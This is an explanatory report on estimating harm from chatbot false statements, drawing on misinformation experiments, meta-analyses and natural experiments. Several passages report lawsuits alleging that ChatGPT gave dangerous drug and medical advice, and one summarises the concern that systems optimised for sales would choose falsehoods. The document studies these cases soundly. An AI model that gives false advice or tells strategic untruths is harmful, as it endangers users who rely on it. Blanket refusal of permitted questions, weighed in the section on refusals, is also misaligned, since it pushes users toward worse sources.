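# Estimating the Real-World Harm of False Statements by Language Models from Research on Misinformation Effects

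## The question, its terms and the chain from false statement to harm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes make false statements when they answer questions. No study directly measures how much harm this causes. The nearest evidence comes from research on misinformation, in which psychologists, economists and political scientists study how false news stories, broadcasts and social media posts affect people's beliefs and behaviour. That research can support only a piecemeal estimate of the harm from chatbots, because several other things must happen before a false statement harms anyone.

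A question about two medicines illustrates the sequence. In a study presented in December 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT real questions that people had sent to their drug information service. One concerned Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, and verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that there were no reported interactions, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far, as Sara Grossman, a lead author of the study, explained in PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). Newer chatbots do better on drug questions but still make mistakes. Gemini's mean accuracy was 97.6% in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*.

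The Paxlovid answer harmed nobody, because the pharmacists were testing the software and had already worked out the correct reply. A patient who takes verapamil every day, catches COVID-19 and asks the same question at home could be harmed, but only if several things happen. She has to believe the answer, and the belief has to be new, since she may already have assumed the two drugs were safe together. Then she has to take both, and because both are prescription medicines, a doctor or pharmacist may notice the combination and stop her. If nobody does, her blood pressure may dip without her noticing, or it may fall far enough that she faints and breaks a hip. Whether the answer caused the harm also depends on what she would have done without a chatbot. She might have called the pharmacy and heard about the interaction, or she might have asked nobody and taken both drugs, in which case the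 wrong answer made no difference.

### Terms

In this report, a *false statement* is a claim in a model's answer that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. The sentence about Paxlovid and verapamil is an example. Leaving out a useful warning does not count as a false statement unless the rest of the answer contradicts the evidence.

*Misinformation* is a wider term than *false statement*. It covers false or misleading content that reaches an audience, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), defines it similarly and gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate but implied that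 the vaccine had killed him, for which there was no evidence at the time. It counts as misinformation but not as a false statement. Some of the best-known findings about misinformation concern content like this, which an audit of chatbot errors would pass as correct.

Three further terms mark how far along the chain a study has measured. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) defines a *belief* as a judgement of probability that links a thing to a property, such as "this pair of drugs is safe". An *intention* is what people say they will do. *Behaviour* is what an observer could see them do, and Lee and Albarracín expressly include inaction. A patient who ticks "I would take both" on a questionnaire has stated an intention, and much research does not go on to measure behaviour. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*,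 a literature review, found that experiments and surveys on self-diagnosis with chatbots relied largely on intentions, with little observation of whether people followed the advice or sought care.

A *causal effect* is the difference between what happened after exposure to a message and what would have happened without it. Researchers usually report it in *percentage points* (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. For example, a fall from 60% to 58% is a fall of 2 pp.

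The *counterfactual source* is whatever the user would have consulted without the chatbot: a search engine, a friend, a doctor or nothing. In one much-reported case, a man who wanted a substitute for table salt (sodium chloride) consulted ChatGPT, took sodium bromide, was poisoned and spent three weeks in hospital. FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* quotes the doctors who wrote up the case, who thought it "highly unlikely" that a human doctor would have mentioned sodium bromide. That is probably right, but a doctor is the counterfactual source only if the man would otherwise have asked one. The doctors also had no access to the conversation, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT made a false statement or correctly answered a different question about bromide.

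### Why correlation is not enough

People who hold false beliefs about a disease often behave differently from people who do not, but the link between belief and behaviour is weak. Lee and Albarracín put the average correlation at 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. This correlation does not show that the beliefs cause the behaviour. Someone who dislikes wearing a mask may stop wearing it first and decide afterwards that the virus is a hoax. Imhoff and Lamberty, in *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?*, concede that their survey findings on COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs cannot rule this out, and van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in conspiracy theories. A third factor can also cause both the belief and the behaviour. A person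 who distrusts health authorities is more likely to believe a false story about a vaccine, and more likely to skip the vaccine even without hearing the story. The same problem applies to chatbots. People who ask whether they can mix two drugs are mostly people who are thinking of mixing them, so a high rate of injury among them would be weak evidence that the answers caused harm.

Random assignment deals with both difficulties. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults and toss a coin for each. People who get heads read the false answer about Paxlovid and verapamil, and people who get tails read a text on something unrelated. Distrust, education, medical knowledge and existing beliefs are then spread about equally across the two groups, as are traits that nobody thought to measure. Because the coin decided who read what, the readers' behaviour cannot have caused their exposure. If, to use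 invented numbers, 50% of the people who read the false answer go on to call the combination safe, against 30% of the others, the answer raised belief by 20 percentage points, subject to chance variation. The average change of this kind, in belief, attitude or behaviour, is a *persuasion effect*. Its interpretation depends on what the control group reads. A comparison with an unrelated text gives the effect of the false answer relative to no answer, while a comparison with search results would give its effect relative to a source people might plausibly have used instead.

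*Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) describes several limits of the method. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to falsehoods that could seriously hurt them, so they cannot give patients a wrong answer about verapamil and observe what they take. Many experiments also test a single message over a short period, so they miss effects that build up through repetition. The paper also points out that most outcomes have several causes, as a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. A user's readiness to trust a chatbot may contribute to a harm, but the false answer is also a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it.

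### The formula

The patient's story turns into arithmetic as follows.

> Expected harm per answer = P(false) × P(newly believed, given false) × P(acted on, given believed) × average loss if acted on

P stands for probability. "Acted on" means that the person does something, or refrains from something, because of the new belief. The loss can be in any unit (money, days of illness, deaths), and the average runs over everyone who acts, including the many who take both pills and feel nothing. To find out what the chatbot adds, one subtracts the harm that would have come from elsewhere:

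> Net harm per answer = expected harm from the chatbot − the same product for the counterfactual source

The result can be negative. If the user would otherwise have relied on a forum that is as persuasive as the chatbot but wrong more often, the chatbot has reduced harm despite its false statements.

Because the factors multiply, small ones shrink the total quickly. If each of the three probabilities is one in ten, one answer in a thousand leads someone to act on a new false belief. Errors in the estimates multiply too, so if the three probabilities are all too high or all too low by a factor of three, the product is off by a factor of 27. The factors must also describe the same class of question. A chatbot might make most of its mistakes on obscure trivia, where they do no harm, and multiplying its overall error rate by the harm from a drug interaction would then give far too high a figure.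 The estimate should instead multiply the factors within each class, such as questions about drug interactions, and then add up the results.

"Newly believed" is the term that people most easily get wrong. In the invented experiment, half of those who read the false answer believed it, but 30% would have held the same view anyway. Only the difference of 20 percentage points belongs in the formula, because the full 50% includes beliefs the chatbot didn't cause. The distinction is less clear in practice, since belief comes in degrees and a false answer may turn a vague hunch into enough confidence to act on.

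The formula also omits the benefit of correct answers. It only subtracts errors from errors, so it doesn't count the injury prevented when a chatbot warns a patient who would otherwise have asked nobody. It leaves out missed corrections too. If a user wrongly thinks the drugs are safe, and a true answer would have corrected her, she is worse off when the chatbot agrees with her, even though she acquires no new belief.

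Acting on a false statement can mean staying at home instead of seeking treatment. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). According to the complaint, as reported by Quartz (2026), ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and to regard the matter as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. These are allegations, but a medical journal has published a similar case. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and was therefore treated late for a transient ischemic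 attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Harm from delay is harder to count than harm from poisoning, because the loss is the difference between early and late treatment, and a doctor who sees the patient late may never learn the reason for the delay.

### Who needs the number

Developers need this estimate to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer. A refusal prevents the chatbot from making a false statement but sends the user to the counterfactual source, the one they would have used without the chatbot. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from a health law centre at Harvard, opposes blanket refusals of questions about drug interactions because, it argues, they push patients toward less reliable sources. Whether that is true depends on who is asking. A refusal may be the safest reply for someone who would ask a pharmacist instead, but the most dangerous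 for someone who would ask a stranger on a forum.

Regulators need it to distinguish errors from injuries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026), describes a study that found a high rate of problematic answers to health questions. The entry's AI-generated assessment classes the harm as "realized or ongoing" because many adults use chatbots for such questions and the answers could mislead them. This reasoning goes directly from the first factor to the last, without evidence that anyone believed the answers or acted on them.

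Courts consider whether a chatbot's statements harmed a particular person. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. According to Deseret News (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT told him kratom and Xanax were safe together and recommended Xanax for his nausea. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version, since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The complaint, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), invokes a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused harm autonomously. His parents must still prove causation. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* notes that Nelson had asked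 about combining drugs and alcohol for months, and the counterfactual, what he would have taken without the answers, is especially hard to establish. Much of the complaint also concerns encouragement, which may be harmful without being false, so the formula does not cover it. In another suit, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents blame their daughter's death on a schedule from ChatGPT for tapering off her anti-seizure medication.

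Individual cases like these cannot be used to estimate the average harm over millions of answers, and knowing that average would not decide any of them. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents, so collections of cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Insurance Journal cites OpenAI's figure that 40 million users ask ChatGPT about health every day. A handful of known deaths among that many conversations is consistent with a minute rate of harm, but also with a much higher rate that nobody records.

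### Early arguments that untruthful AI speech is a harm

Scholars classed false statements by AI as a harm before anyone had tried to measure it. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI* (2021) when GPT-3 was the leading model and few people relied on machine-written text. They worried that a system trained to make sales or attract clicks would pick whatever statements served that end, and that without an added incentive for truth, many of these would be false. One system could then tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people without any intention to deceive.

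*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) considers a standard that would forbid damaging falsehoods, but rejects it because verifying the damage would be expensive, would require tracing causes well beyond the statement itself, and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived. It proposes judging the statement instead. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", claims that a system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The paper also prefers truthfulness (what the system says is true) to honesty (the system says what it believes), because an outsider can check a claim against the world more easily than against a machine's beliefs. This is a sensible rule for conduct, but because it deliberately avoids measuring harm, it doesn't help a developer who must weigh a given rate of falsehoods against the drawbacks of refusing to answer.

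Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), at the Oxford Internet Institute, shifted the concern from strategic lies to small errors. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they argue that subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone are a greater danger than glaring inventions. They call such output "careless speech" and the damage an epistemic harm, which they expect to accumulate slowly in science, education and shared public knowledge. They found only limited, sector-specific duties of truth in EU law, so they propose a new legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. They acknowledge that the harm is hard to quantify and that how readily users believe chatbots needs further research. A formula that counts losses answer by answer would miss most of this harm, because a gradual narrowing of what a society knows has no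 single victim and no single false answer behind it. Their argument is therefore a reason to think the per-answer total is incomplete, but they don't estimate how much it leaves out.

Both papers assume that false statements change what people believe and do. Misinformation researchers had made the same assumption about news and social media, and some had begun to object to it. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem*, reviewed work from many disciplines and concluded that there is only weak evidence that misinformation directly causes the behaviour people blame on it. Writing for a general audience in The Conversation, they described the usual reasoning as a chain from misinformation to bad beliefs to bad behaviour, and said it often rests on tacit assumptions instead of direct evidence.

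## Experiments that show people false stories

Direct evidence about behaviour is scarce partly because researchers seldom look for it. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy et al., 2023) reviewed 555 papers from 2016 to mid-2022 in which researchers showed people misinformation about real-world matters and recorded the response. Most of the papers asked whether participants believed the claim, 10% measured intentions to do something offline, such as getting vaccinated, and about 1% measured behaviour. The papers contained 759 studies, of which 12 measured behaviour. In 11 of those, the behaviour was an online act such as sharing an article or liking a post. The twelfth timed how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory, so none of the studies checked whether participants got vaccinated or how they voted.

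The experiments also tend to be short. The text was usually one or two sentences long, and fewer than 7% of the studies left any delay between showing the misinformation and measuring its effect. These studies are therefore much more useful for estimating the "newly believed" factor of the formula than the "acted on" factor.

### Intentions to get vaccinated

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation, run in September 2020, some months before any vaccine was available. The experiment randomly assigned 8,001 people in the UK and the US to see either recent misinformation about the vaccines or factual information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in the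 UK and 6.4 in the US, relative to the factual information. The uncertainty intervals run from about 4 to 9 points in both countries, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger declines.

Several features of the design may have made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life. The control group read facts about the vaccines, and if those facts made people more willing to be vaccinated, they account for part of the 6-point difference. The other group saw five false items, and after each one the researchers asked whether it made them less inclined to take a vaccine, whether they agreed with it and whether they found it trustworthy. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) suspect that this repeated questioning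 contributed to the result. They add that the decision was still hypothetical, since nobody could yet read anything accurate about a specific approved vaccine. The measure also counts a change from "definitely" to a weaker yes as a loss, even though the person may still get vaccinated.

De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran their own experiments in June 2021, when vaccination was under way. In the first, 1,269 unvaccinated adults from six mainly English-speaking countries each saw three headlines. The control group saw only true, neutral headlines. For the other participants, one of the three was an invented headline for or against the vaccines. One invented headline was about a former Pfizer employee in a fatal crash who had been about to reveal dangerous side effects. Participants then rated their agreement with "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.99 after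 an anti-vaccine headline, 5.01 after a pro-vaccine headline and 4.96 in the control group. In a second experiment, 646 new participants read true headlines for or against vaccination, and these had no significant effect either. A single headline therefore probably has little effect whether it is true or false, and the first experiment is weak evidence that people resist falsehoods in particular.

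By that summer most people had made up their minds. Participants who had earlier said they were against the vaccines averaged about 1.8 on the seven-point scale, so an anti-vaccine headline could hardly lower their scores. Supporters' scores had plenty of room to fall, but they averaged 6.64 after an anti-vaccine headline and 6.60 without one. This is hard to reconcile with the drop among willing people in the earlier experiment, unless the results differed because of the date, the use of five items instead of one, or the questions after each item. The evidence is weaker for undecided people, who seem the most likely to be swayed by a false story. About 425 participants were neutral, or roughly 140 per group if they were evenly spread. They averaged 4.40 after an anti-vaccine headline and 4.37 in the control group, but with so few people the margin of error is about 0.4 points either way,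 so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of a third of a point.

### Four invented stories about COVID-19

An earlier experiment from the same research group tested several claims at once, and the results differed between claims. In *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*, Greene and Murphy (2021) analysed the answers of 3,746 people recruited through an Irish news site in May 2020. Everyone read four true stories and two of four invented ones. The invented stories claimed that chilli peppers might help against the coronavirus, that heavy coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, that a drug company was ignoring complications from its vaccine, and that the programmers of Ireland's forthcoming contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook data. The people who had not seen a given invented story served as its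 control group.

People who read the story about the app reported 5% less willingness to download it. De Saint Laurent and colleagues, summarising the experiment, note that the vaccine story had no significant effect on intentions to get vaccinated. Greene told the European Science-Media Hub that the chilli story had no effect at all (*Ciara Greene*, 2021). UCD's *Warnings about COVID-19 misinformation are being ignored, new study suggests* (2020), a university report on the working paper, says that reading the stories changed two of the four intentions.

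The 5% is a fall in average willingness, which participants rated from 1 to 7, and does not mean that one reader in twenty decided against the app. The average includes everyone who read the story, including the many who thought it false. When the researchers followed up part of the sample, in a paper discussed below, they reported that about 28% had originally rated the app story as more likely true than not, compared with fewer than 10% for each of the other three stories. If the whole effect came from that 28%, a rough calculation gives an average fall of about 18% in their willingness. A small average effect can therefore be compatible with a sizeable effect on the people who believe a claim. The formula's "acted on" factor is the effect on believers, but most experiments report only the average across all readers.

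Some participants falsely remembered hearing the app story before the experiment. They were 7% less willing to download the app than people who had read the story without "remembering" it, Greene wrote in Nieman Lab's *Does reading fake news actually change people's behavior?* (2021). But the researchers could not assign false memories at random, so earlier distrust of the app could explain both the false memory and the reluctance to download it.

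Small average effects can matter when an audience is large enough. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports an estimate, based on this reasoning, that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-sceptical content. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) are among the researchers who find small effects more reassuring. In *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, they consider many claims about the effects of false news overstated or misunderstood.

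### From intention to behaviour

The results so far concern what people said they would do. To estimate effects on behaviour from these answers, we need to know how much behaviour changes when an intention changes. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, but a correlation isn't enough to establish this either, since people may intend to do what they already do.

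*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined the results of 47 experimental tests in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group, and researchers had then compared what the two groups did. Effects were measured in *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On average, a change in intention of *d* = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of *d* = 0.36.

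Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.55, so behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. As a rule of thumb, the fall of about 6 percentage points in Loomba and colleagues' experiment would mean about 3 fewer vaccinations per 100 people who had been sure they wanted one.

The ratio is rough, and McDermott contrasts it with the result of a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau (2012). It also comes from treatments that produced medium-to-large changes in intention. A change as small as one headline produces may carry over to behaviour less well, or not at all. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, point to statistical simulations that also indicate that changing an intention does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

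The ratio could be too low for some misinformation, though. Webb and Sheeran's experiments strengthened intentions, and people who intend to exercise more, for example, must then make the effort to do it. Vaccine misinformation weakens an intention, and skipping a vaccination takes no effort or planning. Weakening an intention may therefore change behaviour more than strengthening it by the same amount, but the 47 tests do not cover weakened intentions.

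### Experiments that measured behaviour

*Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure* (Greene, Brassil and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that used more than questionnaires. Each tested a single exposure to misinformation.

The first study had 2,397 participants and used a fabricated news story about food contamination. The researchers later invited 143 of the participants to a laboratory to taste the foods described in the story. Reading the story had no significant effect on how much people ate, or on attitudes to the food in the full sample. Because the story might simply have been unpersuasive, the researchers ran a second study, with 417 participants, which confirmed that the result was not specific to that story.

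The setting may have weakened the test. A volunteer can reasonably assume that a university would not serve contaminated food, whatever was in the news. But false information can change what people eat. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) describes older experiments in which researchers tricked participants into believing that a particular food had once made them ill. Many of those participants then avoided the food when offered it. A false belief about one's own past illness is more personal than a news report, and presumably harder to dismiss.

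The third study, with 413 participants, concerned climate change. People who had read climate-sceptical misinformation were less likely to sign an online petition, but the misinformation had no effect on the other two behaviours measured. On its own, one positive result out of three would be weak evidence. Even if misinformation affected none of the behaviours, three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about 14% of the time. However, van der Linden had reported in 2015 that American adults signed a pro-environmental petition less often after exposure to climate misinformation. Finding the same effect in two experiments a decade apart makes it more credible. One would also expect petition signing to change first, because it takes a few seconds and does little more than express an opinion, whereas changing what one eats means overriding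 a habit or an appetite.

### The 64 trials taken together

*The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* (Schmid, Altay and Scherer, 2023, *European Psychologist*) reviews 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants in all, including the 2015 petition experiment. The reviewers counted climate change as a health topic. They required each trial to have a control group that saw nothing or something unrelated, so they excluded trials that compared misinformation only with factual information or a correction. This rule avoids the difficulty with the 6-point figure for vaccines.

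Some trials tested several pieces of misinformation, so the review covers 82 separate evaluations. In 40 of them, misinformation had a harmful effect on at least one precursor of behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions. In the other 42, the results were null, mixed or in the opposite direction. The pattern is clearer when the outcomes are listed in the order of the chain.

| Outcome | Evaluations | Harmful effect | Mixed results | No significant effect | Opposite effect |
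|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | 53 | 23 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Intentions | 31 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The share of evaluations with a harmful effect falls from 43% for knowledge and belief to 30% for attitudes and 23% for intentions. This decline would be expected if changes in belief only partly carry over to attitudes, and changes in attitudes only partly carry over to intentions. The two measures of behaviour were the petition and a test of whether vaccine misinformation led readers to write a comment in response, which it did not. No trial measured vaccination, diet or any other behaviour that directly affects health.

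These counts record how often a result reached statistical significance, so they should not be read as probabilities. A trial can miss a real effect because it had too few participants. Some of the harmful effects appeared only in a subgroup, such as current smokers, and researchers who test many subgroups will find some effects by chance. Schmid and colleagues also cannot rule out publication bias, since journals may have published fewer of the null results. Most trials dealt with vaccines, infectious disease or climate change, few with medication or nutrition, and none with alcohol or antibiotics.

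### What a null result can show

The taste test came closer to a bodily consequence than any of the other experiments, so it matters how much its null result rules out. That depends on its *power*, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Schmid and colleagues calculate that a trial with two equal groups needs 620 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 with a one-sided test. Most of the evaluations in their review had fewer participants than that.

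Under the same assumptions, a test with 143 people has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. That chance reaches 80% when the effect is about *d* = 0.42. As a made-up example, suppose people eat 100 g on average, with a standard deviation of 50 g. The taste test would usually fail to detect a 10 g drop caused by a false story. The drop would have to be about 21 g for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

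Even an effect of *d* = 0.2 on eating would be surprisingly large. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite a review by Albarracín and Shavitt that put the average effect of information on attitudes at about that size, across topics such as alcohol use and risky sex. If the contamination story were this persuasive, all of the effect passed from attitudes to intentions, and Webb and Sheeran's ratio then held, the effect on behaviour would be *d* = 0.11. A taste test would need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 143, the researchers could rule out an effect large enough to make many readers refuse the food, but they could not distinguish a typical persuasion effect from no effect.

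The null result for attitudes is more informative. If the full sample of 2,397 was split evenly, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.1. So the story probably had little effect even on what people thought of the food, which would leave little attitude change to affect their behaviour.

#### Repetition

Except for Loomba and colleagues' experiment, which used five items, all of the experiments above tested one brief exposure to a claim. People who see a claim repeatedly tend to rate it as more accurate, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a third experiment, with 1,548 participants, De Saint Laurent and colleagues tested whether repetition also changes intentions. Some people saw an invented vaccine headline once, and others saw it twice, about three days apart. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of the anti-vaccine headlines from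 2.18 to 2.56 on a five-point scale. Intentions to get vaccinated did not fall. They were slightly higher among people who had seen a false headline of either kind than in the control group, though the researchers consider that difference tiny and possibly unreliable.

This result may show that beliefs can change without affecting behaviour, but it could also mean that beliefs didn't change enough to affect it. The midpoint of the accuracy scale, 3, meant "I don't know", and even after two exposures the average participant still rated the anti-vaccine headlines as more likely inaccurate than accurate. Repetition had made people less sure that the headlines were false, but people are unlikely to cancel a vaccination because of a story they still think is probably untrue. Two exposures are also few compared with what a heavy social media user might see in a month.

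Larger amounts of disinformation have shifted attitudes slightly. *‘Flooding’ using disinformation* reports one experiment, with 1,300 participants, on the effects of a flood of disinformation about genetically modified food. Compared with a control group, the people exposed to it became more negative about eating such food (by 0.17 points) and about its effect on the environment (by 0.19 points). Both shifts were a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

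#### Invented claims and familiar ones

Researchers often invent misinformation to be sure that the control group has never seen it. This means that no friend has shared the story, no politician has endorsed it, and participants who are unsure about it have no memory of hearing it elsewhere. That may be part of the reason so few people believed the stories about coffee and chilli peppers. More people believed the app story, and Murphy suspected this was because Irish media had been discussing privacy and contact tracing for weeks beforehand.

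Testing a claim that is already circulating creates a different problem. Many people in the control group will have heard it, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing it once more. Someone who has read ten times that a vaccine is dangerous may already have decided against it. An eleventh article would then change nothing, and the experiment would record no effect, even if the first ten caused the decision. De Saint Laurent and colleagues raise a related possibility about their own results, which is that false stories matter most while people are still forming an opinion.

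#### Debriefing

Researchers who show people falsehoods are expected to correct them afterwards, which cuts the experiment short. In the 2020 study of the four COVID-19 stories, Greene and Murphy showed participants each invented story again at the end, told them it was false and gave them accurate information on the same subject. When they followed up 1,547 participants a week later, the effects on intentions had disappeared. Participants who had read the coffee story in the first round reported slightly less intention to drink more coffee than people who had not yet seen it.

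The effects might have faded even without a debriefing. The researchers had no uncorrected group to compare, because they were unwilling to let people leave with false beliefs about COVID-19 during the pandemic. In the follow-up, however, participants rated the stories they had seen corrected as less truthful than invented stories they were reading for the first time. Forgetting alone would not have lowered belief below that level. Even after a second debriefing, though, about 22% still said they believed the app story.

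Correcting the false stories after an experiment protects participants, but once they have read the correction, their later behaviour no longer shows what the misinformation alone would have done. Debriefing only partly explains the lack of long-term evidence, since Greene and Murphy note that fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the preceding six years reported a debriefing that addressed the specific claims. Many researchers stopped measuring when the session ended. Murphy and colleagues reviewed 759 studies and recorded only two that waited a month or more before measuring an outcome. Experiments of this kind therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the effect of an uncorrected falsehood fades within days or becomes a habit. Researchers who want to observe effects over months have to study broadcasts and newspapers, whose audiences are not debriefed.

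## Natural experiments on television, propaganda and vaccination

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to watch a television host every evening for two months, or choose at random which villages hear that a vaccine sterilises girls. To estimate such effects, economists look for *natural experiments*, situations in which something other than the audience's own views made some people more exposed than others. Comparing the two groups can stand in for random assignment, provided that whatever caused the difference in exposure did not also affect the outcome in some other way. These studies measure vaccinations, infections and deaths, which the experiments on individual readers did not. But researchers have to argue that the comparison is fair, because they did not randomise exposure, and they cannot choose the messages, which may be false, true or somewhere in between.

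### Two hosts on one network

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (*Opinions as Facts*, 2022) studied Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, whose opinion programmes ran back to back on Fox News, a conservative American cable channel. Each drew about 4 million viewers a day in early 2020. A computer analysis of transcripts found that the two programmes had covered similar topics in similar ways in 2019, but their early coverage of COVID-19 differed. Carlson devoted much of his programme on 28 January 2020 to the virus and kept warning about it through February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played down the danger and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March the two hosts were covering it similarly.

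On 3 April the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or over, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked respondents when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more often or avoiding large events. After adjustment for demographics and other viewing, Hannity's viewers had done so about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. About 16% of the sample had changed something before 1 March. Carlson's viewers were 12 percentage points more likely to have done so than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Hannity's were 11 points less likely.

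These differences do not show that the hosts caused the delay. People who didn't want to worry about the virus may have already preferred Hannity, and respondents were recalling dates from weeks earlier. The researchers therefore used official counts of cases and deaths in about 3,100 counties, and a method that does not depend on who chose which host.

### Televisions that happened to be on

An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, changes people's exposure and can affect the outcome only through that change. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated theirs for each local television market by multiplying two shares. The first is the share of televisions switched on during Hannity's hour, excluding those tuned to Fox News. The second is Fox News's share of the local audience outside the two hosts' time slots. These exclusions keep the hosts' local popularity from affecting the instrument.

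The product is useful because the habit of watching television during Hannity's hour adds more Hannity viewers where Fox News is popular. Suppose that habit leads an extra 5 households in 100 to have the television on at that hour. This adds about one Hannity-viewing household per 100 where Fox News has 20% of the audience, but only 0.2 where it has 4%. Late viewing might itself affect infections, since people watching television at home are not in restaurants, and so might whatever makes Fox News popular in a place. The researchers therefore control for each separately and use only the product, which captures the additional Hannity viewing where the two coincide.

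The researchers first use the instrument to predict how much more each county watched Hannity than Carlson. They then compare cases and deaths between counties in the same state with high and low predictions, controlling for age, income, health, politics and other factors. The instrument has to shift viewing, and where it is one standard deviation higher, viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson is about one standard deviation higher. It also has to affect health only through the two programmes, which nobody can prove. The researchers found no significant link between the instrument and any of the county characteristics or political attitudes they checked, although the margins of error were wide for race and median income. The instrument could still affect health through a later programme, if people who switch on for Hannity stay for the next Fox host.

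A second version of the instrument used the time of sunset. Americans' television viewing peaks about two and a half hours after sunset. On 1 February 2020 the sun set at 5:19 p.m. in Philadelphia and at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville, so the model predicts that more televisions were on in Louisville when Hannity started at 9 p.m. in both cities. It is hard to think of a way, other than through Fox News, that sunset time could raise deaths especially where Fox News is popular. This version put the effect on deaths at 29% on 28 March, close to the main estimate.

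### Cases and deaths

The table shows the estimated increase in cumulative cases and deaths when a county's viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson is one standard deviation higher. The direct comparison uses the same kinds of controls but no instrument. A dagger marks estimates not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Date (2020) | Cases, direct comparison | Cases, instrument | Deaths, direct comparison | Deaths, instrument |
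|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 5% | 36% | 0.4%† | 2%† |
| 28 March | 10% | 23%† | 4% | 26% |
| 11 April | 8%† | 10%† | 9% | 33%† |

*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported increases of 34% in cases on 14 March and 24% in deaths on 28 March, so the main results changed little in revision.

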